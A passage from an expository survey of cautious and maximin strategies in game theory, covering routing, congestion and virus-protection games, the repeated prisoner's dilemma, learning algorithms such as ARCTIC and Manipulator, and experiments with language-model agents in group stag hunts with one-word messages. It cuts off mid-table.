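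If a rival might bid any amount, the agent can guarantee itself nothing. It may be able to guarantee a profit if it assumes that rivals avoid bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Suppose bids are whole numbers, the agent values the item at 80, and it knows that its strongest rival values the item at 40. The assumption rules out bids at or above a rival's own value, so no rival bids more than 39. A bid of 40 is then sure to win and leaves the agent a profit of 40. *Rational Competitive Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2001) restricts rivals in a similar way for minimax regret.

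Kasberger and Woodward (2025) study the opposite extreme in auctions of several identical units. Their bidders know only that the other bids obey the auction's rules, and they minimise the largest expected loss this ignorance could cause. Moderate caution need not harm the overall outcome of an auction, since Kesselheim and Kodric (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents*, showed that many known bounds on the price of anarchy still hold when bidders are risk-averse.

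### Drivers who plan for heavy traffic

In routing games, worst-case play can produce better outcomes than equilibrium. In the standard example, two roads connect two towns. The long road always takes an hour, and the short road takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. In equilibrium everyone takes the short road, since it never takes more than an hour, and every trip lasts an hour. If half the drivers took the long road, the short one would take 30 minutes and the average trip 45. The price of anarchy, measured in travel time, is 60/45, or 4/3. This is the highest possible value for networks whose delays rise linearly with traffic, when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

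Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty*, studied drivers who believe that the true traffic on a road is between the reported level divided by r and the reported level multiplied by r. A driver who minimises the worst-case travel time then plans for r times the reported traffic. When r is 1, the result is the ordinary equilibrium. When r is 2, drivers leave the short road until doubling its traffic would make it take an hour. This happens when half of them remain, which is the best possible outcome.

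In any network where delay rises linearly with traffic, selfish drivers who plan for twice the actual traffic choose routes as if they cared about everyone's travel time, or as if they paid an ideal toll. Suppose a road takes at + b hours when its traffic is t. One more driver spends at + b hours on it and slows each of the t others by a hours, which adds 2at + b hours to total travel time. A driver who expects traffic of 2t predicts a travel time of a(2t) + b, which is the same amount.

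Too much pessimism wastes time. Suppose traffic falls to three eighths of its former level. If all the drivers took the short road, each trip would take 22.5 minutes, the lowest possible average. With r at 4, a third of them take the long road instead, because they plan for an hour on a short road that takes 15 minutes. The average trip becomes 30 minutes, again 4/3 of the best. These drivers are planning for more cars than exist. A maximin driver who knew the total number of cars would expect at most 22.5 minutes on the short road and would take it.

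Meir and Parkes also considered drivers who minimise their worst-case regret. Such drivers compare one road's travel time at r times its reported traffic with the other's at its reported traffic divided by r. In the two-road example, they behave like worst-case-cost drivers whose factor is the average of r and 1/r, so they are much less cautious. The table gives the highest price of anarchy in two-road networks of this kind, over all amounts of traffic.

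| Factor r | Drivers minimise worst-case cost | Drivers minimise worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 1.57 |

Drivers who minimise regret do best at r = 2 + √3, about 3.73. (Meir and Parkes's printed formula for smaller r has a 1 in place of an r, which gives impossible values below 1.) For larger networks, Meir and Parkes bounded the price of anarchy only for worst-case cost. It is at most (2 + 2r)/(3r) when r is between 1 and 2, and at most r/2 when r is above 2.

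Real drivers differ in how cautious they are. Meir and Parkes showed that a mixed population does little worse than the bound for its worst type when all drivers share a start and a destination joined by separate parallel roads. They first published this result for every network, but withdrew the wider claim after Brown and Marden found a counterexample.

A road planner who can't change how pessimistic drivers are may still be able to change the uncertainty they react to. *Improving Selfish Routing for Risk-Averse Players* examines adding small random variations to a road's travel time without changing the average. Risk-averse drivers avoid the unpredictable road, so the randomness works like a toll that collects no money. Finding the best variations to add is computationally hard, even on parallel roads with two types of driver.

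### Players who expect to be last in line

Pessimism helps less reliably when there are few players, because there can be several equilibria with different total costs. In *Risk sensitivity of price of anarchy under uncertainty*, Piliouras, Nikolova and Shamma (2016) studied shared resources that serve their users in random order, so that each user waits only for those ahead of it. A risk-neutral player expects to be in the middle of the order, while a player who follows Wald's minimax principle (maximin stated for costs) plans to be last at every resource.

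Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, gave exact bounds for both attitudes and all those between them, again for straight-line delays. The table shows the total delay in the worst and the best equilibrium, each divided by the lowest possible total.

| Players' expectation | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
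| Middle of the line | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| Halfway between middle and last | 1.86 | 1.18 |
| Last in line | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The best outcome is always an equilibrium for players who expect to be served last. If a machine takes an hour per job, its x-th user adds x hours to the total time users spend there, whatever the order of service. A player who expects to be last also plans to spend x hours there. As on the roads, the pessimist's own worst case happens to equal the time they add to the total.

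But pessimism can also keep players in a bad equilibrium. Suppose three players each have two machines, A and B, and every machine takes an hour per job. Each player can run one job on each of its own machines, or one job on each of the other two players' A machines and one on the B machine of the next player in a circle. If all use their own machines, the total time is 6 hours. If all use the others' machines, every A machine has two jobs and every B machine has one, and the total is 12 hours.

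A player who expects to be last in line expects to wait 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 hours under the bad arrangement. Moving back to its own machines would put it third in line at A and second at B, which also takes 5 hours, so it stays. A risk-neutral player expects 4 hours if it stays and 3.5 if it moves, so it moves.

Kleer and Schäfer found the reverse pattern for optimists, who underrate congestion. In the ordinary version of these games, where every user of a resource bears its full load, the worst equilibrium can cost 2.5 times the optimum and the best can cost 1.577 times the optimum. If players count each other user as only 0.625 of a user, the first bound improves to 2.155 and the second worsens to 2.013. This is consistent with Meir and Parkes's result because their model has so many drivers that, when all share the same r, every equilibrium has the same total cost, so there is no worse equilibrium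 for pessimism to preserve.

### Why caution helps on the road and hurts in the stag hunt

The difference is how the cautious action affects everyone else. Selfish drivers ignore how much they slow others down, so too many of them use a crowded road, and caution takes some of them off it. In a stag hunt, each hunter's effort helps the other, and caution removes that effort.

In the two-road example, suppose everyone is on the short road and a tenth of the drivers become too cautious to use it. Their trips still take 60 minutes, but everyone else's fall from 60 minutes to 54. Each cautious driver could now save 6 minutes by switching back alone, so they have a private loss, but their caution has helped everyone else. In the main stag hunt, by contrast, the cautious hunter loses 3 and its partner loses 10.

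Other players' replies also have opposite effects in the two games. When one hunter gives up on the stag, its partner's best reply is to give up too, so caution spreads. When cautious drivers leave a road, its shorter travel time attracts other drivers. If some ordinary drivers had already been using the long road, they would switch to the short road until it took an hour again, so the caution of a few would have no effect.

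Whether caution raises total welfare on a road therefore depends on how crowded the road is. In the two-road example, each driver who leaves the short road lowers total travel time while more than half of the original traffic is still on it, and raises total travel time after that. Caution also doesn't help in the game with two users and two links, because the users need to choose different links and a cautious user who randomises can't help them do that.

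### The price of malice and the fear factor

Some counterparts do intend harm. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) defines the price of malice as the total cost in the worst equilibrium with some malicious players, relative to that in the worst equilibrium with none. The total excludes the malicious players' own costs, since they could otherwise inflate it by hurting themselves. A system can have a low price of anarchy and a high price of malice, or the reverse. Taxes or payments can lower the price of anarchy, but malicious players don't respond to incentives.

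Moscibroda and colleagues model a network of computers threatened by a virus. Each owner either pays 1 for protection or risks a loss of L. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer connected to it. Protection also shields the neighbours, so selfish owners buy too little of it. The malicious players claim to be protected when they are not. The paper compares owners who don't know about these liars with owners who know how many there are but not where, and plan for the worst arrangement. In the second case, the liars can lower the total cost, a gain the paper calls the fear factor.

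In a simplified version, 1,000 computers are arranged in a line and L is 100. An unprotected computer in a cluster of k expects to lose k/10, so its owner buys protection if the cluster would otherwise contain more than ten. If protected computers are evenly spaced, the clusters between them can contain five to ten unprotected computers in equilibrium. The total cost is about 583 with clusters of five and 1,000 with clusters of ten, while the lowest possible cost is about 467.

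Now suppose each owner fears that one supposedly protected computer is a liar. In the worst case, the liar sits next to the owner's cluster and joins it to the neighbouring one, so an apparent cluster of four might really contain nine computers. Owners in clusters of five or more would buy protection. The evenly spaced equilibria now have clusters of three or four, and the total cost is 475 to 520. If a liar does join two clusters of four, the others' expected losses rise by only 4.

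Fear helps in this game because the cautious action is to buy protection, which also benefits the neighbours. If protection worked only when both neighbours bought it too, an owner who didn't trust them to buy it would save the money, just as a cautious hunter in a stag hunt takes the hare.

Meir and Parkes compare their pessimistic drivers to drivers who share the road with extra malicious traffic. The imagined traffic only changes where people drive, while real malicious traffic also delays them. In 2007, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou measured the effect of malicious traffic by how much worse selfish drivers do per unit of it. *The Effect of Malice on the Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (2009) reports that this measure is negative in some networks, where the selfish drivers end up better off, and quite large in others. The same paper measures how much malicious players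 raise the lowest cost that the remaining players could reach if they cooperated fully. In general congestion games, that increase has no upper limit.

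## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with a conditional cooperator

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a maximin agent defects, and it loses nothing by doing so against a counterpart that cooperates unconditionally. If the two meet repeatedly, the counterpart can base each move on the agent's earlier moves, so the agent can lose future cooperation by defecting. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It did very well in a tournament of strategies that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised.

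### Ten rounds against tit-for-tat

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a player who defects while the other cooperates and gets 0. An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Its tit-for-tat partner gets 9. If the agent had always cooperated, each would have got 30. Defection therefore reduces the joint total from 60 to 23, and the partner loses 21 of those 37 points. The agent's best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32, so always defecting loses it 18 points relative to that reply.

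If the agent plays tit-for-tat, it gets 9 against a partner that always defects, one point less than constant defection would earn. Against another tit-for-tat player, it gets 16 more than constant defection would. The two strategies therefore earn the same on average when the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat, rather than always defecting, is 1/(16 + 1), or about 6 percent. Over n rounds the gain is 2n − 4 and the loss is still 1, so the break-even probability is 1/(2n − 3), which is one in three for three rounds and one in 197 for a hundred.

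Tit-for-tat never loses more than that one point, whatever the partner does. It gets less than the security level of 1 point a round only when it cooperates and the partner defects. After the first round, it cooperates only if the partner cooperated in the previous round, which earned it 3 or 5 points. Every later loss of 1 point therefore follows a gain of at least 2 over the security level. Only a first-round loss can go without an earlier gain to offset it, so tit-for-tat guarantees 9 points in ten rounds and 99 in a hundred.

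An agent can cooperate and still guarantee itself an average of at least one point per round. Suppose it defects in the first round, then cooperates only while its running total is at least one more than the number of rounds played. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, it gets 5, then 0 while the partner retaliates, then 3 in each of the last eight rounds, for a total of 29. It can't finish with less than 10 against any partner, because it never risks more than it has already won above the security level.

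| Agent's strategy | Guaranteed total | Against tit-for-tat: agent / partner | Joint surplus forgone | Against its own copy, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 / 9 | 37 | 10 |
| Defect once, then risk only winnings | 10 | 29 / 29 | 2 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 / 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defect in round ten | 9 | 32 / 27 | 1 | 28 |

Both strategies that guarantee 10 points are maximin strategies, but against tit-for-tat one loses 37 points of joint surplus and the other loses only 2. The second, more flexible strategy still defects in all ten rounds against a copy of itself, because neither copy cooperates until the other has.

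### The folk theorem

The folk theorem states that in a game repeated without end, any pattern of play that gives every player more than its security level on average can be an equilibrium, including many cooperative patterns. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual construction. Each player follows the agreed pattern, and if one departs from it, the others hold that player to its security level from then on. Nobody gains by departing if the pattern gives them more than the punishment would.

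In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation passes this test because it gives each player 3, more than the security level of 1. No player would accept less than the security level in any equilibrium, and the threat of being punished with constant defection keeps the other player cooperating. An agent that defects in every round imposes that punishment on partners who have done nothing to provoke it.

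The theorem also allows very unequal equilibria. In one, a player lets the other exploit it in just under two-thirds of rounds, so it averages slightly more than 1 while the other averages about 4.3. An agent that insists only on its security level would accept such terms.

Most real relationships might end after any round. If the chance of another round is at least one half, a player facing a partner who will punish a single defection forever does best by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, which forgives, the chance must be at least two thirds, because a player could otherwise gain by alternating between defection and cooperation.

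Cooperation is no longer an equilibrium when both players know which round is last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither loses anything by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Liu and colleagues note that if a game has a single equilibrium, playing it in every round is the only equilibrium of the finitely repeated game that remains an equilibrium after every possible history. This result applies when each player expects the other to follow the reasoning to the end. Constant defection is a poor strategy against a tit-for-tat player, earning 14 of a possible 32. Liu and colleagues also cite work from the 1980s that modeled players as simple machines with limited memory and found equilibria close to full cooperation even in finite games.

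### ARCTIC and the value of a small stake

In *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) built ARCTIC, a learning method based on the idea that an agent can reinvest what it wins from cooperation. They call a strategy ε-safe (epsilon-safe) if it guarantees at least the security level minus ε, where ε is the agent's risk capital, the amount it is willing to lose.

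The proof that safety and cooperation conflict uses a partner who defects until the agent shows that it will cooperate. With the payoffs above, an agent that cooperates with probability α in the first round lowers its worst-case total by α points, so a perfectly safe agent must set α to 0. Because this partner never cooperates first, the agent then gets 1 point a round forever and misses all the gains from cooperation.

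Repetition makes the conflict much milder. Suppose the agent is willing to lose 0.01 points over the whole game, and its partner's probability of cooperating in each round equals the agent's probability in the previous round. The agent cooperates with probability 0.01 in round one, which uses up the allowed loss. In round two the partner cooperates with probability 0.01, and the agent defects and earns 0.04 points more than its security level on average. It can then cooperate with probability 0.04 in round three. This probability quadruples every two rounds, to 0.16 in round five and 0.64 in round seven, and from round nine the agent can cooperate with certainty. With an allowed loss of one millionth of a point, it could do so from round 21.

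Roman and colleagues prove a general limit on this growth. Let C be the most the agent can gain above its security level in a round, divided by what it loses by cooperating alone. Its chance of cooperating in a round can then be at most the limit for the previous round plus C times the limit for the round before that, so the limit grows each round by a factor of

(1 + √(1 + 4C)) / 2.

When C is 1, the factor is the golden ratio, about 1.62. In the example, C is 4 and the factor is 2.56, while the stake doubles each round on average. The formula is looser because it leaves out what the agent loses by cooperating while its partner is still defecting. Either way, the number of rounds before full cooperation depends on the size of the stake and not on the length of the game, so in a long game the agent loses a negligible share of the total to the delay.

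The exponential growth depends on the strong assumption, stated by Roman and colleagues, that the partner can see the agent's intended probabilities. Suppose instead that the players see only each other's moves, and that the partner defects first and then copies the agent's last move. Until the agent cooperates, this partner is indistinguishable from one that always defects. The agent loses a point each time it cooperates with a constant defector, so if it may lose only 0.01 on average, it can have at most a 1 percent chance of ever cooperating with either partner, however long the game lasts. To be sure of starting cooperation, it has to risk a whole point, as tit-for-tat does. One point is still a small loss in a game of a hundred rounds, so a weaker form of their conclusion still holds.

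### How ARCTIC works and what it scored

The ARCTIC agent plays its best reply to a mixture of two imagined partners. With weight 1 − ε, the partner is an adversary who responds to the agent's choice in whatever way is worst for the agent. With weight ε, the partner is a cooperator who will cooperate in later rounds if the agent's chance of cooperating now is at least x, and defect otherwise.

The safety proof scales payoffs to run from 0 to 1. The mixture is never worse for the agent than the adversary alone, so the agent's best reply to the mixture has an expected payoff of at least the security level. The cooperative partner contributes at most ε to that payoff, so the agent must still get at least its security level minus ε against the adversary alone.

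The agent's risk capital, ε, starts at 0, so the agent first plays maximin. After each round, ARCTIC adds any payoff above the security level to ε, subtracts any shortfall, and caps ε at 1. As a result, ε rises when the partner cooperates and falls when the partner defects.

The agent can lose somewhat more than it has won. Roman and colleagues used prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and a discount factor of 0.9, which makes each round count for a tenth less than the one before. With these values, their condition for cooperating is met once ε reaches about 0.04, although cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 0.25. The proof allows this because the permitted loss is ε multiplied by the range of payoffs over the whole game.

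In simulations of 100 rounds, ARCTIC quickly learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and hardly cooperated with a constant defector. Two ARCTIC agents learned to cooperate with each other much more slowly. Both start with no risk capital, so they could begin cooperating only because 5 percent of moves were random, which occasionally gave one of them a surplus to invest.

Roman and colleagues then trained neural networks to follow the same beliefs, and compared them with an ordinary reinforcement learner and with agents trained to expect only cooperative partners. Over 100 rounds, mutual defection earns each player 25 in both games, while mutual cooperation earns each player 75 in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 in the stag hunt. The table gives each agent's own score.

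| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma: constant defector | Prisoner's dilemma: own kind | Stag hunt: constant hare hunter | Stag hunt: own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.00 | 25.01 | 0.13 | 99.53 |
| Expects cooperative partners | 9.89 | 55.21 | 0.34 | 98.66 |
| ARCTIC, no initial stake | 24.82 | 34.12 | 24.85 | 27.02 |
| ARCTIC, initial stake of 1 | 24.64 | 45.35 | 24.60 | 73.36 |

The initial stake lowered ARCTIC's score by 0.18 points against the defector and raised it by 11.23 with its own kind, so the stake improves its average score if more than about 2 percent of partners are of its own kind and the rest are defectors. In the stag hunt, the loss was 0.25 and the gain was 46.34, so the break-even share is about half a percent. But ARCTIC with a stake still fell about a quarter short of the possible score in the stag hunt. The ordinary learner reached nearly all of that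 score with its own kind and almost none of it against a hare hunter.

The evidence comes from two small games and three training runs per agent. ARCTIC also needs an estimate of its security level and a way to detect cooperation, both of which are hard to get in a complicated environment. It guards only against payoffs below the security level. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that a partner could exploit it by leaving it slightly more than that level and keeping the rest, an unequal split that the folk theorem allows.

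### Learning with a guarantee

ARCTIC uses a fixed model of how a cooperative partner behaves. Other researchers have looked for algorithms that learn how a particular partner responds, with a guarantee that holds even if what they learn is wrong.

The usual guarantees in online learning bound external regret, the difference between what the agent's best single action would have earned against the moves its partner actually made and what the agent earned. This treats the partner's moves as fixed. When two tit-for-tat players cooperate for ten rounds, each gets 30. Constant defection against the same ten cooperative moves would have earned 50, so each player has an external regret of 20, even though constant defection against tit-for-tat would have earned only 14. Liu and colleagues show that any player whose external regret per round shrinks to zero in this game must end up defecting nearly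 all the time.

Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three requirements instead. Targeted optimality requires the algorithm to come close to the payoff of the best reply against a chosen class of partners. Safety requires it to get at least close to its security level against everyone else. Compatibility requires it to do about as well against a copy of itself as in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

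The algorithm's guarantees depend on its target class. *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (Powers and Shoham) targets partners whose moves depend only on the last k rounds, a class that includes tit-for-tat. Even with a memory of one round, a partner can play grim trigger, cooperating until the agent defects once and then defecting forever. An agent can't tell this partner from an unconditional cooperator without defecting, which ends the grim partner's cooperation permanently, so no learner can match the best reply to both.

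Powers and Shoham avoid the problem by assuming that the partner either responds only to the agent's moves or takes every action with some minimum probability after every history. Their algorithm, Manipulator, first offers the partner a deal that gives both players more than their security levels and punishes refusal, while recording how the partner responds. If the partner's behaviour fits the limited-memory model, Manipulator works out the best reply. If Manipulator's average payoff ever drops below the security level, it goes back to maximin.

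Manipulator provably meets all three requirements after a training period whose length depends on the number of possible histories divided by the partner's minimum probability for any action. With two actions and a memory of ten rounds there are 1,024 histories, so the guarantee is practical only against partners with short memories. In tests of 200,000 rounds across many types of game, Manipulator had the highest payoff in self-play of all the algorithms tested. It did less well in games of pure conflict such as Matching Pennies, where no deal can benefit both players.

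Compatibility is a stricter requirement than convergence, which many earlier algorithms aimed for, as *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (2010) points out. Two agents that settle into permanent defection have converged, but they earn much less than they would in the best equilibrium of the repeated game.

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) address the exploitation that ARCTIC allows. Their algorithm also adapts to several classes of opponent, but it switches to a punishment policy when it detects evidence that the opponent is keeping it from earning more than a payoff they consider fair. Its regret per round shrinks to zero against opponents that don't exploit it, while an exploiting opponent's own regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. This gives the opponent a reason to stop, which a guarantee of the security level alone doesn't provide.

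### Partners who adapt without limit

Manipulator's guarantee depends on a limit to how far back a partner can look. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, drop that limit. They assume instead that if the agent settles on one action and keeps to it, its long-run average payoff will be the same as if it had chosen that action from the start, whatever it did before. They set no limit on how long the partner may take to respond.

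Ordinary learners behave this way. A partner using fictitious play, for example, picks the best reply to the agent's average past behaviour. If the agent has chosen one meeting place for 1,000 rounds, it has to choose another for more than 1,000 before the partner follows. An algorithm that tries each option for a fixed number of rounds would wrongly reject the second meeting place.

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no algorithm can reliably match the best single action against every such partner. They use the coordination game with N equally good options. If the agent eventually settles on an option, the partner can choose at random until the agent has almost certainly settled, and from then on match only an option that the agent was unlikely to pick. If the agent never stops exploring, the partner can predict roughly when it will next switch, and start matching only after that. The agent's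 average shortfall from the best action can then be at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N)²

less an amount that can be made as small as one likes. With ten options this is 0.32 out of a possible 1, and it approaches one half as N grows.

Under the theorem, the agent can still guarantee itself 0.1 with ten options, but it can't be sure of getting the full payoff of 1 that a willing but slow partner offers. The partner in the proof is an odd cooperator, since it delays cooperating according to a detailed prediction of the agent's behaviour. There may be no computer program that can make that prediction for agents that sometimes settle and sometimes don't. It is not known whether the result holds for partners that a program could implement. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt only when they expect it to help, which might rule out such behaviour.

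In June 2026, Liu and colleagues reintroduced limits on memory and defined Repeated Policy Regret, which compares the agent's payoff with what another strategy would have earned, given how the partner would have responded to it. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate have almost no such regret, because the only profitable change is to defect in the last round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that change gains 2 points however long the game lasts.

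They then show which conditions an algorithm needs for this regret per round to shrink to zero. The alternative strategy can't change too quickly from round to round, and neither that strategy nor the partner can have perfect memory. They illustrate the condition on the partner's memory with an extended prisoner's dilemma. The partner opens with one of two signals. In round two it copies or reverses the agent's first move, depending on the signal, and then it repeats its own last move forever. The agent makes its first move before it knows the signal, so at least half the time the partner ends up defecting forever. The partner needs to remember only one round, because repeating its own move preserves the effect of the first round. Powers and Shoham exclude this partner by requiring partners to play every action with at least a minimum probability.

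For their positive results, Liu and colleagues assume that the influence of past rounds on a partner fades exponentially. One of their algorithms, which considers changing the strategy in one round at a time, requires that in a two-player game the partner's chance of taking any action differ by a factor of no more than 8/7 between any two histories. Tit-for-tat violates this condition because it always cooperates after cooperation and never after defection. Under the condition, one act of cooperation can raise the partner's chance of cooperating by at most about 7 percentage points in the next round and by less than 1 percentage point in the round after. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these increases add less than half a point to the agent's payoff, while cooperating gives up at least 1 point. The best reply to any partner who meets the condition is therefore to defect.

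The algorithm can still help in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single round. Liu and colleagues tested it in a version where hunting stag is worthwhile only if a player is more than two-thirds sure that its partner will do the same. Over 10,000 runs with random starting strategies, pairs that used the algorithm reached the stag equilibrium more often. Another of their algorithms requires only that partners have a fixed memory length, take every action with some minimum probability and change their strategies slowly, so it can handle a tit-for-tat player who occasionally makes a mistake.

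### Reading or simulating the other program

An agent that can inspect its counterpart's program may not have to risk cooperating first. In a single prisoner's dilemma, it could predict the counterpart's move and cooperate only if the counterpart would cooperate with it, which earns 3 from a willing partner and never less than 1. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, cite earlier work in which agents with access to each other's code cooperate through simulation, and show what can go wrong when the simulated agent randomises. In their example, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. Each of them gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates, and Bob takes all her money if it defects. Her maximin choice is not to lend. For $2,000 she can simulate the robot first. If this reveals its exact move, there is an equilibrium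 in which both do better than when she doesn't lend. If it reveals only the robot's probabilities, Bob can lower its chance of cooperating to 83.3 percent, where Alice's average profit from lending is zero and she can't recover the cost of the simulation, so the only equilibrium is for her not to lend. The simulation helps again if she can also make a safer loan, which gains each of them $10,000 or loses her $25,000. Bob then has to keep the robot's chance of cooperating at about 88 percent or more to get the full loan, which leaves her an average profit of almost $6,000 before the cost of the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation helps in a given game is NP-hard in general, so there is unlikely to be a simple test for it.

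## Language-model agents in group stag hunts

Language-model agents can rarely inspect each other's programs, so they have to judge their partners from messages and past moves. Researchers have recently put such agents into stag hunts with up to ten players. Each agent receives the rules, the payoffs and the history of play as text, and replies with its choice. Whether it should choose the hare depends heavily on how many partners it needs to catch the stag.

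### How sure a hunter has to be

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) and *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) use the same four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10. If anyone hunts hares, each hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunters get nothing. Hunting hares is the maximin choice because it guarantees 3.

An agent that hunts stag gains 7 if the other three do too and loses 3 otherwise, so it breaks even when the chance that all three hunt stag is 0.30. If each partner hunts stag independently with probability p, the agent gains on average only when p³ exceeds 0.30, which requires p above about 0.67.

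*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) uses a ten-player game in which hunting stag pays 20 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare pays 12. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the probability that all nine partners join is above 0.60. If partners decide independently, each must join with a probability above about 0.94. If the partners were nine copies of one model that always chose alike, each would only need a probability above 0.60.

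Some group stag hunts can succeed without every agent. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 4 for a successful stag hunt, 2 for a hare and 0 for a failed hunt, and its main setting requires only three of five agents to hunt stag. For stag to match the hare payoff on average, an agent needs an even chance that at least two of its four partners will hunt stag, which takes a probability of about 0.39 for each partner.

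| Group | Stag hunters needed | Break-even probability per partner | Total, all hunt stag | Total, one hunts hare | Total, all hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents | 4 | 0.67 | 40 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 agents | 10 | 0.94 | 200 | 12 | 120 |
| 5 agents | 3 | 0.39 | 20 | 18 | 10 |

In the four-player game, one cautious agent gives up 7 and lowers the group's total payoff by 37. In the ten-player game, it gives up 8 and lowers the total by 188, so its partners take about 96 percent of the loss. As in the minimum-effort game, the most cautious member determines what everyone gets. When only three of five players need to hunt stag, a single cautious agent gives up 2 and the others lose nothing.

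### With and without a one-word message

Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play the four-player game for three rounds, but don't report how many of these games they ran. The agents were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, each from a different developer. In one version the agents chose without communicating, and in the other each first broadcast one word to the group. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending one doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff or commit the sender to a choice.

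| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one-word messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same model family | 52.2% | 100% |

In the mixed groups without messages, hunting hares was the best reply to partners who would not hunt stag. But one word from each agent changed nearly every choice, so the agents were willing to cooperate and only doubted each other. If they all hunted hares, each earned 9 points over the three rounds out of a possible 30. The most successful word was "stag", which made up 73 percent of messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

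Cheap talk works well in this game partly because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so no agent gains by lying. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a public goods game, where the incentives are different. Each of four agents received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Agents could then pay to punish each other. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. An agent that kept all its tokens for ten rounds would have had at least 200 if nobody punished it.

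Messages also raised cooperation among GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview agents from zero to full. Madmoun and Lahlou present this as confirming their findings on stronger models, but the test used the public goods game with a multiplier of 4, so it doesn't show how those models play a stag hunt. With four players, an agent gets back exactly one token for each token it contributes, so contributing doesn't lower its payoff.

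### Agents that say "stag" and hunt hares

El Mir and colleagues had the same four models play the four-player game for five rounds, with one-word messages, in 20 trials per condition. They then replaced one or two agents with a script that always broadcast "stag" but always hunted hares. In another condition, one scripted agent broadcast "stag" but hunted hares only half the time. The table gives the share of the remaining honest agents that hunted stag in each round and their average payoff per round.

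| Scripted agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% | 8.0 |
| One, always hunts hares | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% | 1.5 |
| Two, always hunt hares | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% | 1.7 |
| One, hunts hares half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% | 2.4 |

A group can never catch the stag with an agent that always hunts hares, so caution was justified once the first round exposed the lie. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hares in every trial and averaged 2.42 a round, almost exactly what an agent earns by trusting once and then taking 3 in each of the four remaining rounds. Qwen and Llama usually kept trying for the stag and averaged 0.45. A maximin agent would have earned 3 a round.

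Caution did more harm when the scripted agent hunted hares only half the time. If the three honest agents had all kept hunting stag, they would have succeeded in half the rounds and averaged 5 each. Instead, they shifted to hunting hares at different times and averaged 2.37, less than if they had all been cautious from the start. Hunting stag was worthwhile for each agent only if the other two each did so with a probability above about 0.77, and by the second round the probability was lower than that.

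These results give a rough idea of when a message channel is worth having if some agents may lie. Honest agents averaged 8.0 with no liar and 1.5 with one constant liar. If groups without messages all hunt hares, as the mixed groups of Madmoun and Lahlou apparently did, each agent gets 3. The channel therefore adds 5 to an honest agent's payoff when there is no liar and subtracts 1.5 when there is one, so it is worth having if the chance of no liar is above about 23 percent. For agents that stop trusting after one betrayal, the loss is only 0.6 and the threshold is about 11 percent. This calculation combines two experiments with different settings. El Mir and colleagues didn't include a condition without messages, so we can't tell from their results how much of the harm came from the lie and how much from having a hare hunter in the group.

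### Telling agents that some messages are hidden

El Mir and colleagues also tested groups without liars in which they limited the messages agents could see. In a ring, each agent saw the words of two neighbours. In a star, one agent saw everything and the others saw only that agent's word. Only some groups knew about the limits. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

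| Who sees whose messages | Agents know the arrangement | Agents don't know |
|---|---|---|
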